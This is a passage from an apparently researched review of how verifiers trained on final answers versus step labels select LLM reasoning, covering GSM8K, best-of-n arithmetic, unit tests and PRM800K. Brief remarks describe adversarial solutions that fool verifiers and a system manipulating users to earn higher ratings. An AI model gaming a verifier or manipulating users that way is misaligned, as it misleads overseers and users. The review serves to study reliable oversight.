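| Prompted, reinforced on right answers | Majority voting | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Imitation, reinforced on right answers | Majority voting | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 20.2% |
| Imitation | Majority voting | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| Prompted, reinforced on right answers | Answer-trained verifier | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Imitation, reinforced on right answers | Answer-trained verifier | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
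| Imitation | Answer-trained verifier | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
| Imitation | Step-trained verifier | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| Prompted, reinforced on answer-trained verifier's scores | Answer-trained verifier | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Imitation, reinforced on answer-trained verifier's scores | Answer-trained verifier | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Imitation, reinforced on step-trained verifier's scores | Step-trained verifier | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

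The most important comparison is between majority voting and the answer-trained verifier for the same generator. For the imitation generator, trace error fell from 11.4% with majority voting to 4.4% with the verifier. It also fell for both generators reinforced on right answers, and in all three cases it fell at both ends of the range. Trace error covers only solutions with right answers, so a verifier that merely recognised right answers would have no obvious way to reduce it. These verifiers were selecting sounder solutions from among those with the same right answer, although their training included no labels for soundness.

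The verifiers seem to develop this preference even with very little human-written reasoning to learn from. Those for the imitation generators started from a model already trained on human-written solutions, but those for the prompted generators started from the raw language model. Trace error also fell for the prompted generators, from 19.8% to 12.4%, although the only human-written reasoning in the whole procedure was the five examples in the prompt.

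Smaller differences in the table are much less certain. Reinforcing the prompted generator on the verifier's scores instead of on right answers appears to cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, but if both annotators have to agree, the figures are 2.1% and 2.6%, and the advantage disappears. The annotators agreed on whether a whole solution was correct 87% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues print five examples of trace errors and say they would have passed one of them, which an annotator had rejected because of a blank step. The step-trained verifier's small lead over the answer-trained one (3.5% against 4.4%) is also well within the noise, and the step-trained verifier had started from the other's parameters.

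### Closer to the step labels than to its own

Uesato and colleagues also compared the answer-trained verifier's predictions with human step labels and final-answer labels on 162 solutions containing 913 steps. The predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77% of the time, even though the verifier was trained only on final-answer labels.

Part of that gap arises because a solution can begin well and go wrong later. If the first mistake is in the fifth step, the step label for the first step is "correct" but the final-answer label is "incorrect". No verifier can detect a mistake that the generator hasn't made yet, so its scores for many early steps will inevitably differ from the final-answer labels it was trained on.

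The last step gives a fairer comparison, because the final answer is visible by then and the two labels differ only for false positives. Uesato and colleagues report that the verifier still agreed more with the step labels. This is better evidence that it was judging the reasoning, but it comes from only the few false positives among the 162 solutions.

Their explanation is that a verifier can learn to recognise correct steps more easily than it can compute the answer internally, so it learns to judge the steps as a by-product. They also found that declining to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest verifier scores cut the system's final-answer error about fivefold for the imitation generator, but only threefold for the prompted generator reinforced on right answers. They tentatively suggest that a verifier can judge its confidence from the steps more reliably when trace error is low.

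They warn that this result may not generalise. It may depend on how much harder it is to compute the answer without the written steps, and on how rarely wrong steps lead to right answers in these problems. In other settings, bad behaviour can help produce the rewarded outcome. Their example is a system that gets higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

### Why the two studies disagree

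The warning explains much of the StrategyQA result. On GSM8K, the imitation generator was right 58.9% of the time when it answered once. If 11.4% of those right answers had flawed reasoning, as in the sample chosen by majority voting, then about 14% of its flawed solutions reached the right answer. On StrategyQA the figure was 54%. A verifier that could spot every flaw but could not tell which answer was right would minimise its loss by scoring flawed solutions at about 0.14 on GSM8K and 0.54 on StrategyQA. It would score sound solutions at 1 on both, so the gap between sound and flawed solutions is much smaller on StrategyQA, and other clues to the answer can easily outweigh it.

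Reasoning flaws in GSM8K answers are also easier to see. *AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) trained a verifier on final-answer labels for GSM8K and tested whether sudden drops in its score from one step to the next coincided with calculation errors, where the two sides of an equals sign do not match. Flagging every step at which the score at least halved gave a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.90. Stricter thresholds raised precision to 0.94 and lowered recall to 0.80. This verifier had clearly learned to detect bad arithmetic. Such errors can be found by comparing parts of the text, but recognizing that Supreme Court justices do not serve nine-month terms requires outside knowledge.

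The amount of training data may matter just as much. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions to each of 7,118 training problems, or roughly 680,000 labelled solutions, and their verifier had 70 billion parameters. Kawabata and Sugawara had 1,318 examples and a model a tenth of the size. OpenAI's 2021 verifiers did not help when the training set was small, so the baseline on StrategyQA might have improved with more data. Neither study separates the effect of the amount of data from that of the questions.

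Kawabata and Sugawara's results on other datasets partly support the explanation by problem type. Choosing positive examples by their reasoning raised rationale accuracy by only 4.9 percentage points on DROP, where they say flawed reasoning rarely reaches the right answer. The gain was 8.8 points on StrategyQA and 14.1 points on ARC-Challenge. The ARC-Challenge result fits the explanation less well, because a blind guess among several options succeeds less often than one on StrategyQA's yes/no questions.

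The second premise is therefore too strong as a general claim, because on school arithmetic a verifier can learn a good deal about reasoning from final answers alone. Final-answer labels look less promising for competition mathematics. Most of the unsound solutions that Guo and colleagues studied still reached the right answer. The flaws in such solutions are also mostly gaps in logic, and miscalculations, which answer-trained verifiers catch best, are the rarest. Neither Uesato and colleagues nor Kawabata and Sugawara tested competition problems, but these problems largely lack the conditions that made final-answer labels work on GSM8K.

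### Later tests of what verifiers attend to

Newer experiments change part of the verifier's input and measure the effect. Xu and colleagues did this with several reward models. Most were trained on step labels, but one, with eight billion parameters, was trained on final-answer labels. For each problem from four mathematics benchmarks, this verifier chose among eight solutions generated by a small Llama model. The table gives the average accuracy of the final answers.

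| What the answer-trained verifier saw | Accuracy of selected answers |
|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of the steps | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the steps | 32.6% |
| Full solution with a different question | 24.0% |
| No selection (a single answer) | 24.8% |

Hiding the question from the verifier reduced the 10.4-point gain from selection by only 3 points. A verifier that cannot see the question can hardly be solving the problem and checking the answer, so most of the gain must come from signs in the solution itself. This agrees with Uesato and colleagues' explanation. But such signs cannot reveal every error. Candidate A in the duck problem forgets the muffins, but its arithmetic is consistent, so nobody could find the mistake without reading the question.

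Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge consistency rather than whether the reasoning leads from the question to the answer, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The verifier did use the question when it had one, since pairing solutions with the wrong question eliminated the gain. The test also counts correct final answers, so it cannot show whether the selected reasoning was sound.

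Training on step labels does not necessarily fix the problem. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that changes in style hardly affected step-trained verifiers but that they often failed to penalise reasoning whose meaning had been corrupted, and it describes them as fluency detectors.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct later test in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They checked whether verifiers accepted the ProcessBench solutions that have a right final answer but at least one wrong step, which make up 15.3% of the benchmark. Verifiers trained on final-answer labels accepted more of these solutions than verifiers trained on step labels did. When model size increased from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the answer-trained verifiers accepted even more of them, while the step-trained verifiers accepted fewer.

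Lee and colleagues count this in favour of answer-trained verifiers because a solution may correct an early mistake. Some of these solutions surely do. But ProcessBench marks only the first wrong step, not whether the solution later repairs it, so the set mixes repaired solutions with false positives. If the goal is sound reasoning, a verifier fails when it accepts the false positives. Larger answer-trained verifiers accept more of the set, as one would expect if they are moving towards the ideal verifier, which accepts all of it.

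Verifiers trained on final-answer labels do use the intermediate steps, though. Lee and colleagues also replaced those steps with steps from other solutions and left the final step in place. This would not have affected a verifier that looked only at the answer, but performance dropped significantly. It dropped further for the 7-billion-parameter verifiers than for the smaller ones, so the larger verifiers evidently rely more on the steps. Still, it is far easier to notice that steps belong to another solution than to notice that one step in an otherwise relevant argument does not follow.

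## What best-of-n selection does with a verifier's mistakes

Two premises of the argument against final-answer labels remain to be examined. The first is that best-of-n selection passes on or enlarges a verifier's mistakes, and the second is that this matters even when the final answer is right. Arithmetic mostly settles the first, but the second depends on what people use the solutions for.

### Two perfect verifiers

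Suppose that 20% of a generator's solutions to a problem reach the right answer through sound reasoning, 30% reach it through flawed reasoning, and 50% reach a wrong answer. The system samples eight solutions and uses a verifier to choose one. The verifier could be a perfect answer-checker, which is the ideal result of training on final answers and recognises every right answer but ignores the reasoning. It could also be a perfect judge of soundness.

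The answer-checker returns a right answer 99.6% of the time, because it fails only if all eight candidates are wrong, which has probability $0.5^8$, or 0.4%. But it picks at random among the right answers, and only two-fifths of those are sound, so it returns a sound solution 39.8% of the time. The judge of soundness returns a sound solution 83.2% of the time, because it fails only if none of the eight is sound, which has probability $0.8^8$, or 16.8%.

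| Candidates | Answer-checker: right answer | Answer-checker: sound solution | Judge of soundness: sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 30.0% | 36.0% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 39.8% | 83.2% |
| 32 | 100.0% | 40.0% | 99.9% |

The answer-checker's rate of sound solutions stops at 40% however many candidates it sees. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for a verifier that accepts or rejects each candidate, when the system then picks at random among the accepted ones. If a sample has probability $s$ of being accepted and probability $a$ of being both good and accepted, the chance of returning a good one is

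$$S_n = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right).$$

The bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, and $a/s$ is the share of accepted candidates that are good. Extra samples raise only the bracket. Iyengar applies the formula to right answers, but it also works for sound solutions. Here the answer-checker has $a$ = 0.2 and $s$ = 0.5, which gives the 40%. A verifier that also rejected half of the right answers with flawed reasoning would have a ceiling of 57% and reach 55% with eight candidates. Even a partial preference for sound reasoning, like the one Uesato and colleagues found on school arithmetic, therefore brings a gain that extra sampling cannot.

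Averages over many problems are harder to predict, because the mix of right and wrong candidates varies widely between problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a right answer 96% of the time. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### How more candidates can lower accuracy

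In the formula above, success never falls as $n$ grows, but it can fall when the system returns the candidate with the highest score. Suppose 1% of candidates are wrong but score higher than all the others. At least one of them appears in 8% of batches of eight, 63% of batches of 100 and 98% of batches of 400, and best-of-n returns a wrong candidate in each of those batches.

Suppose half of all candidates are right, 1% are wrong but overrated, meaning the verifier scores them above every right one, and the verifier judges the rest perfectly. Best-of-n then returns a right answer with probability $0.99^n - 0.49^n$, the chance that the batch contains no overrated candidate minus the chance that it contains only ordinary wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 50% with one candidate to 93% with six, then falls to 37% with 100 and 2% with 400.

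Cobbe and colleagues blamed the decline they saw beyond 400 candidates on "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Since the decline came so late, such solutions must have been much rarer than 1% on most problems. They settled on 100 candidates, which captured most of the benefit. They also improved on plain best-of-n by letting several top-ranked solutions vote, so that a single overrated solution could not decide the result.

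Iyengar proves that, on any one problem, the accuracy of best-of-n converges as $n$ grows to the share of right answers among the highest-scoring solutions. Accuracy keeps improving with more candidates if the verifier is most reliable at its highest scores, and falls if those scores go to convincing mistakes. The same scorer can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. Taking the top-scoring solution from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, gave 86–93% on MATH-500 but about 43% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where selection with a single call to a model judge gave 46–49%.

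Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *ROC-n-reroll* that best-of-n results with few samples cannot, in general, predict results with many. They study the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of right solutions it accepts against the share of wrong ones it accepts as the threshold varies. They prove that the shape of this curve determines the accuracy of best-of-n on each problem. When $n$ is large, accuracy depends on the strictest thresholds, which hardly affect the results when $n$ is small.

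Adding verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so selection hardly changed. On GPQA the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine verdicts added 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates.

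### The same problem in programming

Unit tests play roughly the same role for programs as final-answer labels do for mathematical solutions. A program can pass every test and still be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of a function that should return the positive numbers in a list. One model's version also turned decimals into whole numbers, and it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

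Researchers sampled programs from many models for two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to check which accepted programs worked. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger suites more often. This limits how much resampling can help. If a weak model's accepted programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model cannot match the strong one, however many programs it samples.

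Iyengar reports that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding above because the two measure different things. GPT-4o's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes so few that most of its accepted programs still work.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts to allow before giving up. They gave a working program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for an accepted program with a hidden bug. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that test, even when computation carried no penalty. If the penalty for a hidden bug was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

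Repeated rejection is evidence that a task is hard. In one model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. The first attempt has a 56% chance of producing a correct program that is accepted and an 11% chance of producing an incorrect one that is accepted. After one rejection, the probability that the task is hard rises to 83%. If the first two programs are rejected, the third attempt has a 15% chance of yielding an accepted correct program and a 21% chance of yielding an accepted incorrect one. If accepting an incorrect program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average.

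The experiments cover only code, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any verifier that accepts some bad solutions.

### Theory for an imperfect reward model

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on how much best-of-n can lose. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of the verifier's scores on the generator's own samples, and $R_{\max}$ the highest possible reward. Let $C$ measure how far the generator would have to shift its output to match some better way of answering; it is large when the generator rarely produces good responses. Once $n$ is large enough, the expected shortfall in true reward against that better way satisfies, up to a constant factor,

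$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; R_{\max}\,\frac{C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} \;+\; \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term shrinks as $n$ grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows because the batch also contains more of the unusual responses that the verifier scores inaccurately. If the verifier gives full marks to the 1% of overrated candidates in the earlier example and scores everything else correctly, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.01 and the second term is $\sqrt{n/100}$. At 100 candidates this term reaches 1, which is all of the available reward, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

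Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which the loss grows with $\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the upper bound is not simply too loose. These are worst cases and don't show that accuracy will fall with any particular verifier. In their experiments on GSM8K with the OASST reward model, however, accuracy rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while the score of the selected response stayed high.

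One remedy is to draw a candidate at random instead of always taking the one with the top score. Each candidate's chance of being drawn is proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold, so a slightly higher score makes it only slightly more likely to be chosen. The guarantee for this method provably does not get worse as $n$ grows. The designer still has to choose how strongly to favour high scores, and the ideal setting depends on the verifier's error, which is usually unknown.

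*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) compares methods by win rate (how often one method's response beats another's) rather than by average reward. The paper finds that best-of-n is already optimal by that measure if $n$ is well chosen, but that too large an $n$ still lets the system exploit the verifier's errors.

Mistakes can do more damage when a verifier discards partial solutions during writing, because a good line of reasoning discarded early can't be selected later. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that this kind of search beat plain repeated sampling when it produced one solution but fell behind as the number grew. In one setting it trailed by about 20% at 32 solutions.

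### Checking the selected solutions by hand

Most of this work counts correct final answers. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning in the selected solutions as $n$ grew.

The experiments used six open generators: three general Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and three Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 to 72 billion. The generators attempted 100 problems from MATH, 90 from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2024, and 100 from the olympiad benchmark Omni-MATH. A 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model scored whole solutions for best-of-n selection or weighted voting. A smaller verifier trained on individual steps guided two kinds of tree search, which build solutions one step at a time.

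Automatic accuracy is the share of problems on which the selected solution has the right final answer. For manual accuracy, annotators also checked every step and rejected solutions with missing steps, faulty logic, miscalculations or misunderstood concepts. They could ignore small slips that did not affect the answer. One Llama-3.1-70B solution to an AIME problem fails this check. It lists seven steps, such as "Derive a formula for the sum of intersection sizes", without carrying out any of them, and then gives the right answer, 245.

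Both kinds of accuracy generally rose with $n$ for every selection method, but the gap between them remained. Larger batches therefore brought more sound solutions, though the usual scores still overstated how many. The false-positive rate was higher on harder benchmarks and for the general models. On AIME, with 256 candidates, Llama-3.1-70B had a higher rate than the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because Llama skipped steps and made logical errors.

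The gap was wider still for pass@n, which was far above best-of-n on automatic accuracy but much closer to it after the manual check. This is to be expected, because if a model cannot solve a problem soundly but guesses the answer 2% of the time, 256 samples will include a right answer 99.4% of the time. Part of pass@n's lead over best-of-n therefore comes from lucky guesses that a good verifier should reject, so the lead overstates the room for better verifiers.

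Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test models that produce long chains of reasoning, which have since become standard, or methods that repeatedly revise one solution. The manually checked sets are also small. Because the study did not compare verifiers trained on different labels, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from final-answer labels and how much from generators that wrote few sound solutions. The results support the weaker version of the third premise: selection passes on flawed reasoning, but in these tests it did not clearly make the problem worse as $n$ grew.

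### When only the answer matters

Someone who needs only the answer may reasonably prefer the perfect answer-checker. In the opening example, it returns a right answer 99.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the judge of soundness if that judge picks at random whenever it finds no sound candidate. A verifier that ranked sound solutions first and other right answers second would match the answer-checker on right answers and the judge of soundness on sound solutions, but real verifiers often have to trade one off against the other. Better reasoning also does not necessarily lead to better answers. Kawabata and Sugawara's method for picking sounder training rationales changed task accuracy only slightly.

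Majority voting costs less than a verifier and is hard to beat. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) took 32 samples per GSM8K problem from a small model and selected among them with a verifier whose verdicts the researchers corrupted at random:

| Selection method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| Verifier with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Majority voting | 45.5% |
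| Verifier with 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| No selection | 20.9% |

A verifier that is correct on 70% of solutions does much worse than a vote. Even a 10% error rate leads to many wrong selections on hard problems. If only 5% of candidates are right, a verifier with that error rate correctly accepts 4.5% of all candidates and wrongly accepts 9.5%, so about two-thirds of the candidates it accepts are wrong.

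Careful verification may also improve accuracy too little to justify the extra computation. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compared a verifier that checks each step with a majority vote over eight samples, which used about the same number of output tokens. The verifier was right on 92 of the 105 answers it certified over three runs, and the vote was right on 29 of 35. The verifier's lead was about five percentage points, or fewer than two answers in 35.

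Voting still fails when the generator produces the same wrong answer more often than the right one, and a good verifier can do better in these cases. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), replacing a majority vote over 32 samples with a verifier cut the selection error from 24.7% to 3.1% on Countdown, a number puzzle. The paper argues that a verifier is most valuable on hard problems, which is also where the Minerva researchers found the most cases of flawed reasoning with a correct answer.

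### When the reasoning matters

In teaching, the reasoning usually matters most, so candidate E in the duck problem would be a poor example to show pupils. A tutoring system must also judge pupils' own work, and checking only the final answer helps little with that. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that no model judge matched expert grades of real students' solutions more than 38% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 82% of the time.

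People who oversee a model also rely on its reasoning to decide whether to trust an answer, so a fluent but invalid argument gives them false confidence. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trains a verifier on wrong solutions that another model writes to fool it. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and better at picking right solutions from batches that were half right and half wrong. This training reduces the number of wrong answers that the verifier overrates, but it does not directly address right answers with bad reasoning.

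A proof consists entirely of its argument, and selection can help a lot if the verifier judges that argument. Dekoninck and colleagues raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36% with standard best-of-n methods, and to 47% with a method that ranks the proofs.

Questions with no known answer are the most important case. Suppose nobody knew the largest constant $C$ for which $a + b \geq C\sqrt{ab}$ always holds. A solution that tries a few pairs and reports 2 would be right, but nobody could tell that from the solution. A proof would settle the question, but a high score from an answer-trained verifier is weaker evidence. The score reflects how often similar solutions were right on problems with an answer key, and new questions may differ from those problems.

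Flawed reasoning can also cause problems later, even for people who want only answers, because developers often train new models on selected solutions. Stroebl and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both warn that such data will include bad solutions, but neither group measured the effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence against this concern. It reports that base models often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, whereas a model further trained with rewards for right answers reasoned rigorously. However, a small language model judged the reasoning, and the graduate students in Guo and colleagues' study rejected about half of the right-answer solutions from other models trained with the same kind of reward.

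## Step labels from human graders

A person reading candidate E's solution to the duck problem line by line would mark 16 − 7 = 8 as wrong, even though the final answer is right. Step labels record these judgments, so a verifier trained on them learns both whether and where a solution fails. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues showed that a verifier trained on enough step labels also gets better at choosing correct final answers.

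### What a grader marks

The grader reads a solution in order and checks whether each step is true and follows from what comes before it. Under the usual convention, the grader stops at the first wrong step. Candidate E would get "correct" for 3 + 4 = 7, "incorrect" for 16 − 7 = 8, and no label for 8 × 2 = 18, although that is also wrong.

One reason to stop labeling at the first error is that later errors usually depend on it. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) explains that the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset ignores later errors for this reason. Stopping there also limits the graders' work. Lightman and colleagues point out that without an answer key, a grader has to find a mistake before rejecting a solution, so recording where the first one occurs takes little extra work.

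These labels don't show whether a step helps. "Sixteen is an even number" is a correct step in the duck problem, and a solution could continue in that way for twenty lines and graders would mark every line correct. The labels also don't show whether the solution recovers after its first error. Omissions are hard to label too. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in their instructions to expert graders that when a proof misses a case, there is no concrete step to mark as wrong.

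### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the steps in solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. That is about 80 times as many step labels as Uesato and colleagues had for school arithmetic.

Graders labeled each step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous. A step could be ambiguous because it was technically valid but misleading or a poor idea, for example. The neutral label let the researchers decide later whether to count such steps as correct.

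The researchers mostly gave graders solutions that the current verifier scored highly but whose final answer was wrong. The verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. They chose such solutions because a verifier learns little from one with an obvious mistake. Several times while collecting labels, they retrained the verifier on the new ones and used the updated version to choose the next solutions.

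Because this method favours wrong answers, a final-answer label would also have rejected most of the flawed solutions in PRM800K. This is a drawback for catching false positives, because the verifier has to learn what bad reasoning looks like mainly from solutions with wrong answers, then recognise it in solutions with right ones. That may work well for bad algebra, which looks the same in both. It is less certain to work for guesses and unjustified leaps, which are more typical of solutions with right answers.

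### Results on MATH and on fresh exams

The main test used 500 MATH problems that were not in the training data. The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each method chose one. The step-trained verifier chose a correct answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the answer-trained verifier and 69.6% for majority voting. Its lead over the answer-trained verifier grew with the number of candidate solutions, which suggests that it was less likely to select a rare wrong solution because of a mistakenly high score.

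The underlying language model may have been trained on some of the MATH problems. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the test, with 100 candidate solutions per question, on exams released after the model's training data was collected. These were three Advanced Placement (AP) science and mathematics exams for US high-school students, and the AMC mathematics competitions.

| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | Answer-trained verifier | Step-trained verifier |
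|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The step-trained verifier came first on every exam. The answer-trained verifier did worse than a plain vote on all three AP exams, so it seems to have generalized less well to unfamiliar questions. Each exam is small, though, and on AP Physics the step-trained verifier beat voting by only two questions.

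All of these scores depend only on whether the final answer is correct, which is what the answer-trained verifier learned to predict, so its lower scores need explaining. Lightman and colleagues argue that step labels make it easier for a verifier to learn where solutions go wrong. If a ten-step solution ends in a wrong answer, the first error could be in any of the ten steps, and a verifier trained on final-answer labels has to infer which one from many other examples. A step label identifies it directly. Final-answer labels add little information on hard problems, because most solutions to them contain an error.

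The results therefore show that step labels help a verifier choose solutions with correct answers. Nobody graded the reasoning in the chosen solutions, so it is unclear how often that reasoning was sound.

### Separating the labels from the data

The large-scale comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the two verifiers learned from different solutions. The answer-trained verifier had 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, over ten times as many as PRM800K contains. The step-trained verifier had fewer solutions, but Lightman and colleagues had picked them to expose its mistakes. These differences favour opposite verifiers, so their net effect is unclear. The researchers found that adding the PRM800K solutions to the answer-trained verifier's data did not improve that verifier.

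A clean comparison would need far more human labels than they could afford. They instead used the large step-trained verifier as a stand-in for the graders. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and the researchers trained small verifiers on identical sets of these solutions with three kinds of label:

- Step labels from the large verifier.
- One label per solution from the large verifier, based on its judgment of the steps.
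- One label per solution from checking the final answer.

Ending the step labels at the first error helps keep the comparison with single-label training fair. The step labels then add nothing to a single label from the same verifier when a solution is fully correct, and only the position of the first error when it is flawed. Labeling later steps would give the step-trained verifier a larger information advantage.

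When each verifier chose among 500 candidates, step labels gave the best results at every training set size. Since the solutions were the same, the advantage must come from the labels. The single label from the large verifier came second and was noticeably better than the final-answer check.

Those two kinds of single label each give one verdict per solution, without locating the error. They differ only where the large verifier's judgment disagrees with the answer key. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between them to false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning. If so, labeling such solutions correct makes a verifier worse even at choosing right answers. The same algebra slip is labeled 0 in one solution and 1 in another, so the verifier can't use it as a reliable clue.

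This explanation is plausible but not certain. The large verifier also makes mistakes, and its verdicts may be easier for another model to imitate than the answer key, because they depend only on what that verifier can detect in the text. Checking a sample of the disagreements by hand would show how many were false positives.

Lightman and colleagues treat the single label from the large verifier as the more relevant baseline because they think MATH may overstate the problem of false positives (right answers reached through wrong steps). In the *ProcessBench* counts, however, solutions with right answers contained wrong steps more often on olympiad problems than on MATH. Final-answer checking is the realistic alternative for harder mathematics, and its disadvantage may be larger there than on MATH.

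The experiment also helps explain why Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference in final-answer error between the two kinds of verifier. In the small-scale results, a little step supervision did about as well as a lot of final-answer supervision, and outperformed it as the number of step labels grew. Uesato and colleagues also used different problems, from school arithmetic, where few solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

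Methods that make a system safer often make it less capable, and this loss of capability is called an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues describe the tax for step labels as negative, because the labels reward reasoning that people endorse and also improved performance in their experiments. However, the experiments used the labels to select solutions, not to train the generator, so they do not show that a generator trained on such rewards would reason more honestly.

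### Choosing which solutions to label

The researchers used the same small-scale setup to measure how much careful selection reduces the number of labels needed. They trained a small verifier on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more per problem. Of the solutions they chose for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, whether right or wrong. From the trend lines, they estimated that this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random.

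The saving in labels may not last as the dataset grows. With 200 solutions chosen per problem, the result fell slightly below the trend, probably because 200 is a large share of the 1,000 available. Retraining the selecting verifier as labels came in should have helped, but it made training unstable, and the researchers could not find out why. The figure of 2.6 also comes from labels produced by a model, so the saving could differ with human graders.

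ActPRM, a later method in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, instead requests new labels only where the automatic signals are uncertain. Because it doesn't filter by the final answer, it could in principle show graders more false positives.

### From step scores to one solution score

A step-trained verifier gives a probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is correct, but best-of-n selection needs one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues compared two ways of combining the $T$ step scores:

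$$S_{\text{product}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad S_{\text{minimum}} = \min_{t}\, p_t.$$

The product of the verifier's step scores estimates the probability that every step is correct. That probability equals the probability that the first step is correct, times the probability that the second is correct given that the first is, and so on. Labels that stop at the first error train the verifier to predict these conditional probabilities, because graders label a step only if they accepted every step before it. The product therefore does not assume that errors are independent.

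The minimum treats a solution as only as good as its weakest step. A geometric mean, which is the product raised to the power $1/T$, would remove the effect of length. Three invented solutions show how the rules differ:

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps: 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Twenty steps, all 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Twenty steps: nineteen at 0.99, one at 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

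The product ranks the three-step solution above the twenty-step one, although every step in the longer solution scores higher than two of the three steps in the shorter one. The minimum ranks the longer solution higher. The geometric mean does not penalize solutions for having more steps, but it gives 0.85 to a solution with an almost certain error, so it is a poor choice for detecting flawed reasoning.

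Some penalty for length is reasonable, because a longer argument has more places to go wrong. If the probabilities were accurate, splitting a solution into finer steps would not change its score, since a step at 0.95 could become two steps at about 0.975 with the same product. But a verifier penalizes length too much if it gives only 0.97 to even obviously correct steps, such as 9 × 2 = 18. A sound solution with fifty such steps scores 0.22, while a five-step solution with four steps at 0.97 and one at 0.50 scores 0.44.

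The choice of how to combine step scores made little difference on MATH. Multiplying the scores and counting neutral steps as correct did best, but taking the minimum or counting neutral steps as wrong came within a percentage point. PRM800K has about eleven labelled steps per solution, which limited how much the product's penalty on long solutions could accumulate. The penalty could matter far more for reasoning models that write hundreds of steps. Zheng and colleagues list one method, CoLD, that corrects step-trained verifiers for length bias.

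### Cost and disagreement

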